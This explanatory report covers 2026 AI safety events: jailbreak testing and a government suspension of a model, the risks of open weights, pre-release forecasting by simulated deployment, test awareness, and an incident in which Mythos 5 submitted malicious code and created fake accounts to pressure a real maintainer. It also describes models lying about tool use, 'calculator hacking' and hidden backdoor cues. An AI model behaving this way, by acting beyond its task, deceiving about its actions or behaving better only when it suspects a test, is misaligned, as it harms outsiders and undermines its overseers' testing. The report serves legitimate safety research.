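| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier method to the launch version | A working Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks |
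| 10a Labs, a testing company | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on a ransomware task | No jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final cybersecurity safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions, then some multi-step attacks |

None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks most or all hacking tasks at once. A universal jailbreak is much more dangerous than one that works for a single task, because the attacker has to find it only once.

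The launch announcement cited more than 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing without a universal jailbreak. The testers attacked Opus 4.8, protected by the same kind of classifier and a slightly different probe, rather than Fable 5. They also had no API access, so they couldn't heavily automate their attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. Criminals using the public API can write software that makes thousands of attempts and starts again after each one.

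The UK institute came closest. Its testers could sometimes get Fable 5 to take several malicious steps in a row, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a long attack, and they were still improving their method when the model went on sale. They warned against using the two days to judge the strength of the safeguards, since they had spent part of that time adapting their tools. Anthropic expected the classifiers to survive "several days of continuous attack" by top experts. It claimed that a universal jailbreak would take a lot of time and resources to find, so it could notice the attempt and respond before anyone used the technique widely.

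### Two further pathways to harm

Because the model was generally available, Anthropic's assessment of harm from the model's own misbehaviour also covered the possibility that it might undermine the work of other AI companies and major governments. Both pathways to harm had already applied to Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but not to Mythos Preview, which was never available to the public.

Anthropic has more difficulty assessing both pathways when it doesn't know who its users are. Its terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models, and Anthropic counts this as a moderate protection because Claude can't sabotage a rival's research if the rival doesn't use it. But a rival's engineer with a personal account is hard to tell apart from other programmers. The classifiers against frontier AI development help more, since they respond to the work rather than the person.

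For governments, Anthropic relies partly on officials being slow to adopt new technology. It says it can't fully rule out a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that an outsider plants by corrupting the training data and that appears only in certain circumstances. It knows of no successful attack of this kind, but backdoors are harder to test for because it has a limited view of how governments use its models. Anthropic rates its own monitoring as only a weak protection on both pathways, though it expects users would probably notice if a model behaved clumsily or inexplicably.

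### The June 2026 suspension

The US government intervened three days after Fable 5 became public. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the findings.

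On June 12, Anthropic received an export control order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, it cut off access to both models for everyone.

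Anthropic complied but objected. According to its June 12 statement, the letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that if the same standard applied to everyone, recalling commercial models over such findings would stop nearly all new releases by the leading companies.

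Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in later tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of the exploit.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also causes more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. On June 26, the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the order.

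### What the suspension says about safeguards

Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, but they may not have reached anything dangerous. Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a margin of safety, and it says the technique reached only into this margin. An observer who learns only that "the safeguards failed" can't tell whether the failure was of this kind or one that would help an attacker take over a bank's network.

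The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the answers Amazon's researchers obtained added little to what attackers already had, but weaker evidence about what someone might have built from the same technique. The UK institute's testers needed about two days to extend a jailbreak for single questions into one that sometimes worked for several steps. A government that had just seen a new bypass might reasonably have wanted a few days to find out what it made possible. This would have been a better argument for a brief review than for an immediate order against all foreigners.

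The new classifier's 99% figure also has to be adjusted for retries. If one attempt in 100 gets through and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one answer. Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. If so, repetition does little harm. Researchers from CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, tried the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

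Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many tasks it works for, how much skill and repetition it needs, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion. For a public system, how easily others could find a jailbreak matters most, because one that spreads on social media can reach thousands of people before the provider fixes it.

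By September, Anthropic had decided to give the public much of what it had blocked in June. Fable 5.1 lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code, which is close to what Amazon's researchers had needed a special prompt to get. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 had fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, though more than Opus 5. It also reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. It raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because of the incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, not because of anything the public had done. Anthropic kept the division between Fable and Mythos for version 5.2 in November.

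### What it says about identity

The order sorted users by nationality, which is very weak evidence of their purpose. It would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while barring a Canadian hospital's security team. In practice, both lost access, along with the organisations that Anthropic had already vetted for Mythos 5. Vetting can show that a security company is honest without establishing the nationality of each of its engineers.

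Even a passport check at sign-up would not have been enough. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for affected businesses from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that an export can also happen through a company's own software. Suppose a bank in New York has built Fable 5 into its programming tools, and one of its programmers is an Indian citizen. Anthropic sees a request from an American bank. To comply, the bank would have to know which employees, contractors and automated agents could reach the model, including through services that choose a model automatically. The firm describes the order as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model, and advises companies to prepare for others.

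Anthropic's new classifier couldn't distinguish Americans from foreigners, but the government still lifted the controls, and foreigners regained access to Fable 5 without having to prove anything. A change in safeguards had therefore resolved, at least for the time being, a restriction based on identity.

Identity checks could still help keep banned users from returning with new accounts, because a ban would then apply to a person instead of an email address. The provider would only need to know that two accounts belong to the same person, not where that person was born. But it still would not know what the person intended to do, and honest users would have to hand over documents that someone might later steal.

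### Open-weight release

The provider of an open-weight model lacks even the controls Anthropic had over Fable 5. Copies run on other people's computers, so the provider can't see requests, ban a user, improve a classifier after an attack or switch the model off. Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 for everyone on a Friday evening. If it had published the weights, existing copies would have kept working whatever the government ordered.

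An attacker who runs the model privately can also make a million attempts without anyone counting them, limited only by computing power. They may not need that many, because they can delete any outside classifier and fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. A developer that publishes weights therefore can't base a safety claim on monitoring or on filters staying in place. It has to argue that the model can't do serious harm even after such changes, or that the model adds little to what people can already get elsewhere.

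Keeping the weights private doesn't remove this danger completely. Anthropic judged that a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It did not think such states were making this a priority. Distillation is a slower route to a similar result. Someone who collects enough of Fable's answers could train a model with some of its abilities and publish it without protections.

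The case for openness is still strong. On June 12, every business that depended on Fable 5 lost it within hours because of a dispute it had no part in. A business running a downloaded model would have been unaffected. Hospitals and banks can keep their data on their own machines, without negotiating over what a provider retains. Defenders can turn to an open-weight model when a commercial one refuses to help, as Hugging Face did in July. Open weights also let outsiders do safety research that a company's terms of service would forbid, including much of the work on how documents and fine-tuning weaken refusals.

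Much of the risk may also exist already. Anthropic defended Fable 5 by saying that other models, including Kimi K2.7, could do what Amazon's researchers had made it do. The same argument supports publishing a model whose dangerous abilities are no greater than those of models people can already download. It doesn't support publishing Mythos 5, which is far better at writing exploits than Opus 4.8. Anthropic's case for giving the public that model relied on classifiers, which anyone with the weights could remove.

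Developers can wait until an ability is common before they publish weights that have it, although some developer still has to go first. Waiting at least leaves time to correct mistakes. Anthropic blocked vulnerability searches in June, watched what happened, and allowed them for Fable users in September. The developer of an open-weight model can't start with loose restrictions and tighten them later, because the people it most wants to stop will keep the old copy.

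## Do tests before release predict how a model behaves in use?

Even a developer that keeps its weights private has to choose its first safeguards before the public has used the model, and it bases that choice on tests. Most safety tests consist of prompts picked because they were difficult or dangerous, or had caused trouble before. These prompts help testers find out how badly a model can fail, but testers learn much less from them about how often it will fail, because most users ask about other things.

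OpenAI has tried to forecast directly how often a model will misbehave in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations that people had already had with one ChatGPT model, had a newer model write the next reply, and measured how often the newer model misbehaved. After its release, they made the same measurements in real use.

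### Replaying old conversations

Deployment simulation starts with a uniform random sample of messages that users sent to the old model. For each message, the researchers delete everything that came after it in the conversation, then have the new model answer in an environment meant to resemble the real product. If a user asked GPT-5.2 to find the cheapest train to Leeds, for instance, the researchers would replace its answer with one from GPT-5.4 and could check whether GPT-5.4 claims to have searched when it hasn't.

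An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The researchers then finalize the list of categories and the instructions for a grader, another AI model that decides whether an answer belongs in each category. The share of answers in a category is the forecast. After release, the same grader applies the same instructions to the new model's real conversations, so OpenAI can check the forecast.

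The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Its 20 categories range from hate and sexual content to inventing the results of a search. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered the main GPT-5.4 forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

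### How accurate the forecasts were

A developer deciding whether to release a model would like to know at least whether a problem will become more or less common. Across all categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time when the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In the subset of categories covered by OpenAI's usual adversarial prompts, which had made earlier models misbehave, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the adversarial prompts were right 54% of the time.

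Those percentages stand for 12 and 7 cases out of 13. Three of the adversarial prompts' six misses concern extremism. Every model passed every extremism prompt, so the scores could not show a change, even though the rate in real use rose, fell and rose again. Without extremism, the simulation's lead shrinks to 9 against 7 out of 10 cases. Those misses should still count, because a test that every model passes is a poor forecasting tool, but the lead depends on very few cases.

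The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. Some of the results for GPT-5.4 were much better than that and some were worse:

| Incidents per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
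| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is impressive because the simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. The last row, calculator hacking, is the study's worst failure. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. A developer who trusted the simulation would have thought this problem was nearly solved, but its rate tripled, reaching 21 times the forecast.

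The simulation also failed to beat the simple assumption that every rate would stay where it was with the previous model. It came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66, when a value below 0.05 would usually count as evidence of an improvement). It did worse than the no-change assumption on 6 of the 9 rates that changed by less than a factor of 1.5, and better on 8 of the 11 that changed more. But a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change more.

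The simulation predicted rates better than the adversarial prompts did in six of nine comparable categories (p = 0.047), but that result includes corrections the team made after seeing the outcomes. The March forecasts, the only ones OpenAI registered before the release, did not clearly beat the adversarial prompts (p = 0.13). The simulation looks useful for spotting large changes, but a safety claim that uses one of its rates would need a wide margin of error.

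### Why the largest errors happened

A forecast can go wrong because the test environment differs from the real product, or because people have different conversations with the new model. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues later simulated GPT-5.4's replies in conversations that people had held with GPT-5.4 itself. If $r_{\text{old}}$ is the simulated rate on the GPT-5.2 conversations, $r_{\text{new}}$ the simulated rate on the GPT-5.4 conversations and $r_{\text{real}}$ the rate in use, then

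$$\frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r_{\text{real}}} = \frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r_{\text{new}}} \times \frac{r_{\text{new}}}{r_{\text{real}}}$$

The left-hand side is the total forecast error. The first factor on the right comes from the changed conversations, and the second comes from the mismatched environment. If one factor is above 1 and the other is below 1, they partly cancel.

The test environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched the real product perfectly, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so it must account for at least an eightfold error in the forecast for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was their software for generating replies, which differed from ChatGPT's. OpenAI has since fixed this difference.

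That is encouraging, because a company can fix its own test software but can't control what people ask. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were successive versions of the same product, and people presumably used them in similar ways. Williams and colleagues warn against applying the result to a model with greatly expanded tools or abilities. If a new model could book flights, for example, people would start asking it to, and the old conversations would contain few such requests.

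### Which settings the forecasts cover

The main study used ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded traffic from employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex, as well as temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Its estimates apply to only part of consumer use, and they can't support claims about how a model behaves in a bank's assistant or for OpenAI's own engineers, even if the weights are the same. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5 on self-harm, the system prompt made a difference of 38 percentage points, which shows how far behaviour on a chat site can differ from behaviour through an API.

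The method also misses very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. The grader judges only the model's replies, so finding out whether anybody came to harm requires studies of people using models.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their next step depends on files, websites and other services that may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on the live versions could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues tried to avoid these problems using roughly 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used Codex. Another model simulated the responses of the agent's tools. It had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past responses from the same tools, and read-only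 versions of network services.

To test realism, the researchers showed a GPT-5.4-based judge a real and a simulated continuation and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were also similar to the real ones. This is good evidence that agent sessions can be simulated convincingly, at least for coding inside one company. It's weaker evidence about forecasting, because the researchers give predictions for the next model, GPT-5.5, without comparing them with its later use.

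Outside researchers can't normally get a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the chat experiment with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share their chats in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With 100,000 of these conversations per model, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would do better on a given category 63.9% of the time. An outside auditor could use such forecasts to roughly check a company's claims about its chatbot. Nobody has shown that the method works for agents, and it may work less well for other companies' models, since all the conversations were with ChatGPT.

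### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it may be in a test. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its test results will overstate how well it behaves in use.

Traditional tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked it which came from tests. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests, and mistook 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations for tests. It recognised the tests from exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution". In simulated deployment, three measures of the model's awareness of being tested were all within a factor of 2.6 of their level in real use. This may be the method's greatest advantage, because the model has little reason to treat the simulation differently from real use.

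More recent models very often consider whether they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2, covers the institute's testing of models before release. In one of those tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). This figure doesn't show whether the model was convinced it was being evaluated, whether it behaved differently as a result, or whether it would be less suspicious in real use.

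Anthropic has looked for an effect of test awareness on behaviour by reading the model's internal activity. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test seems to have shaped a definite choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The complaint is fair, because a model that always suspects a test but behaves the same anyway would be easy to assess.

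Good results are hard to interpret without this estimate. A new model that misbehaves less often in a test than its predecessor may have learned to stay within limits, or it may have become better at detecting when it is being tested.

Let $s$ be the share of test runs in which a model suspects a test. The measured rate of misbehaviour is

$$r_{\text{test}} = s \times r_{\text{suspicious}} + (1 - s) \times r_{\text{unsuspicious}}$$

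Suppose, with invented figures, that a model suspects a test in 96% of runs and misbehaves in 3% of all runs. If suspicion makes no difference, it would also misbehave 3% of the time in use. If it never misbehaves when it suspects a test, all the misbehaviour comes from the other 4% of runs, and it misbehaves in 75% of those. The overall test result is the same in both cases. Testers can narrow the range of possible rates in use by reporting separate rates for runs with and without suspicion, but they would need a very large test to get enough runs without it.

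Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. In UK AISI's tests, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. UK AISI did not conclude that models would never do so in real conditions, partly because the two models might have recognised the tests.

### The July 2026 incident

A model may also misbehave because it believes nothing around it is real. In July 2026, UK AISI was testing whether Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the cybersecurity safeguards used on Anthropic's public models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations.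 In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas", so it might have mistaken them for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They went back to just before the model submitted the malicious code and edited the summary of earlier work that it would continue from. They added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. A simulator without internet access then supplied the results of the model's actions.

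Telling Mythos 5 that its target was real did not lower the attack rate. It continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. Yet with only about four additions, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the task. When the summary included an explicit instruction not to attack, the model attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

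Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. Asking a model what it ought to do is therefore weak evidence of what it will do partway through a long task. A company that deploys an agent should also state what is off limits rather than rely on the agent to infer it from the likely harm.

The replay can't show how often Mythos 5 would get into such a situation, because every run began when it was already about to attack. With 25 runs, the true attack rate under the explicit instruction could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The instruction was also in a summary of earlier work, while a business would normally put it in the system prompt, where it might work better.

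To find out how common the behaviour is, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each model started with a summary of failed attempts at the challenge. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
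|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into obstacles or expected to, such as being unable to open an account. A company that gives the agent working accounts would remove those obstacles, and GPT-5.5's zero might not last. Opus 5.5's reasons would still apply, if its written reasoning reflects why it stopped.

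Opus 5.5's result has a different weakness. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its alignment was being tested in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. The improvement from 60% to almost nothing could therefore come from better training, greater awareness of being tested, or both. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which explanation is right. The experiment can't separate them because the newer models differ from Mythos 5 in both respects.

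By contrast, the 32% result for GPT-6 Astra could be an overestimate. In 89% of runs, it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, and a model that thinks its victim is imaginary may attack more readily than it would in real use. But Mythos 5 also said that its target was simulated, although the maintainer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real.

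More realistic tests would reduce both problems, but the July test was realistic largely because it had access to the real internet. UK AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after the incident. On October 1, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most testing, with live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. These changes protect outsiders, but they may make it easier for a model to detect that it is being tested.

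### The limits of black-box testing

Black-box testing examines only a model's outputs. Srivastava (2026) proves in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* that such tests can't reliably measure the risk from a model that reacts to a cue that is rare in tests but common in use.

The proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one that produces exactly the same outputs unless the prompt contains the cue. Their outputs are completely different when it does, so a single prompt with the cue would be enough to tell them apart. The cue appears in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of test prompts and at least a share $\delta$ of real ones. The tester draws $m$ prompts independently from the test collection and can't observe real use.

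The chance that none of the test prompts contains the cue is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. If none does, the two models give identical answers, and the tester has to give both the same risk estimate. At least one estimate must then be wrong. If $L$ is the difference in average harm between replies with and without the cue, on a scale from 0 to 1, then no method can guarantee an average error below

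$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

Suppose the cue appears in one in 1,000 test prompts and in half of real requests. Suppose also that the unsafe model always does maximum harm when the cue is present and none otherwise. Its true risk is then 0.5, and the safe model's is 0.

| Test prompts | Chance of never seeing the cue | Lower limit on the average error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 0.113 |
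| 1,000 | 37% | 0.046 |
| 2,996 | 5% | 0.006 |

Srivastava calculates that a tester needs 2,996 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing the cue. Running that many is practical, but the tester would need about three million if the cue appeared in one test prompt in a million.

Choosing each prompt based on earlier answers doesn't necessarily help. Srivastava constructs models whose cues are scattered at random, so every new prompt has the same small chance of containing one. Srivastava also constructs a model whose cue is hidden by a cryptographic secret, so no tester with realistic computing power could find it without the key. That second result depends on standard but unproven assumptions in cryptography, and on the tester being unable to use the model's own check for the cue.

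These are worst cases, and Srivastava doesn't claim that ordinary training produces such models. Mythos 5 wasn't one in July, since it misbehaved during a test, where people could study what it had done. Real models may also show signs of the behavior without the cue, which would make testing easier.

Still, the proof helps explain why deployment simulation is promising. If a model reacts to signs of real use, an exam-style test may almost never contain those signs, while replayed conversations contain them about as often as real ones do. Simulation doesn't help with cues that are missing from the old conversations. For example, a model that misbehaved only when it could alter its successor's training code would pass a replay of any number of consumer chats.

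The cue doesn't have to involve testing. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose makers tested it on very few snowy roads. A driver in a snowy region would encounter such roads on nearly every trip.

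## Does the same system become less safe with different users?

Safety tests can leave out some kinds of users, just as vehicle tests can leave out snowy roads. Even users who mean no harm differ in health, finances and knowledge, so the same answer can help one person and hurt another.

Suppose two people ask a chatbot how to clear their credit card debt faster, and it tells both to put every spare dollar towards the cards. Someone with savings and a steady job can safely follow this advice, but someone a week from missing the rent might lose their home. A tester who sees only the question and the answer would rate the advice the same for both.

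### Rating advice for a particular person

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) measured how much safety ratings change when the evaluator knows who is asking. The researchers used Reddit posts to develop questions that anyone might ask, six on each of eight themes in health and personal finance. Professionals with experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, each described by 14 facts, such as income and debts. The highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, for example a low income, a chronic illness and nobody to help them.

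GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without any information about the client. OpenAI's o3 rated each answer twice, once for a generic user and once for a particular client, on a scale from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). Both ratings reflected how likely and how severe any harm would be, and whether the answer included enough safeguards.

The answers scored about 5, or "safe", for a generic user and 5 to 6 for clients of low vulnerability. For clients of medium vulnerability, the score for health advice fell to about 4, while the score for financial advice stayed about the same. For highly vulnerable clients, both scores fell to 3, or "somewhat unsafe", with all three models.

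The direction of this result is unsurprising, since the professionals had to invent people whom bad advice would hurt more. The size of the gap is less certain, because nobody checked o3's ratings against those of human experts. Given a list of someone's problems, o3 may also rate an answer lower for ignoring them, even if they are irrelevant to the question.

Real users often say something about themselves, which might let the model give safer advice. To test this, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the client to each question. One version used the facts professionals considered most relevant to safe advice, and another used the facts regular chatbot users said they would be most likely to mention. With this extra information, scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, but a gap of about one point remained between the ratings with and without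 the full profile.

It made no significant difference which list the facts came from. On health questions, the two top-five lists shared an average of 4.5 facts, so users seem to have a good idea of what matters. The remaining gap could come from the nine facts left out, or from models making too little use of the five they were given. But people may say less in a real conversation than they predict in a survey. They may also say more, because chatbots can ask questions and some now remember earlier conversations, whereas the experiment allowed only one message.

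### Members of the public with medical questions

To benefit from a model's advice, a user must also describe the problem well enough for the model to recognise it, then understand the answer and act on it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this in a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK, run between August and October 2024 with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Those models are now far out of date, so the percentages don't describe current models, but few other studies compare a model working alone with the same model used by the public.

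Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions for each scenario. Participants imagined they had the symptoms, chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. Some used one of the three models. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

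| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a model | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |
| People without a model | 1.76 times the odds of people with one | No significant difference |
| Simulated patients with a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People who used a model were worse at naming relevant conditions than people who did not, even though the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when they had the whole scenario. In conversations with people, the models mentioned one about 69% of the time. One reason is that they often didn't get the information they needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely, and in 16 the user's first message left out important details.

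Second, people often failed to use a correct suggestion. They named a relevant condition only about half as often as the models had mentioned one. The models suggested about two possible conditions in a typical conversation, and 34% of these suggestions were correct. The conditions people finally listed were correct 38.7% of the time, barely better than a random choice from the models' suggestions.

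The 94.9% probably overstates how well the models did, because an answer counted as correct if any one of its conditions was on the doctors' list. People named an average of 1.33 conditions, and a model that names more has more chances to be right. The gap between models alone and people with models was much smaller for the level of care, where everyone had to choose one of five options.

The usual substitutes for human testing would not have revealed the problem. In several cases a model scored over 80% on medical exam questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patients, the simulated patients did better than real people, and their success at naming conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to how well people did. Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI does, would preserve the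 vague way people describe their symptoms, but it can't show whether the user would have understood the new reply.

### Systems that interview the user

Nobody appears to have directly repeated the trial with 2026 models and published the results. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), the closest follow-up, is a much larger Google study that ran in the Fitbit app from June 2025 to April 2026. It randomly assigned 13,917 people to one of five chatbot versions to discuss their own symptoms instead of invented ones. One version used Gemini 2.0 Flash with almost no special instructions and left users to decide what to mention. The other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses.

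The researchers checked these lists against diagnoses that some participants later reported receiving from a healthcare provider. The four versions that interviewed users included the right diagnosis among their top five about 28% more often than the version that let users lead. It made little difference whether the chatbot followed a doctor's standard questions or chose its own. The chatbots' lists were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations, though the doctors couldn't ask questions themselves.

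An interview therefore seems to fix much of the first problem in the UK trial, which was that people left things out. The study provides much less evidence about the second problem, because Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's diagnoses, not what people did with them.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), another Google trial, compared two systems built on the same model. In the trial, 802 US adults used either a plain chatbot or an assistant that took them through a series of steps, including a list of questions for their doctor. The structured assistant helped more, though preparing for an appointment is less risky than deciding whether to have one.

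Ordinary users don't always make a model perform worse. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the same medical cases in two formats. One was an exam-style prompt that required a single-letter answer and did not let the model ask questions first, and the other was written more like a patient's message. Accuracy was 63.6% with the exam-style prompt and 70.1% with the patient-style message. A rigid test may therefore understate how well a model would do with the public, at least when the patient's message contains the important facts.

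### Novices in a laboratory

For dangerous abilities the concern is reversed, because a user who can't use the model well is less of a threat. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete five practical tasks. The tasks involved general skills with both beneficial and dangerous uses. Half the participants could use the internet but no AI models. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block risky requests.

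Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that is not significant. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected the models to more than double the success rate, from 12% to 27%.

The models may still have helped. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the steps of each. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data fit a modest benefit or none, and make a very large one unlikely for these users and models.

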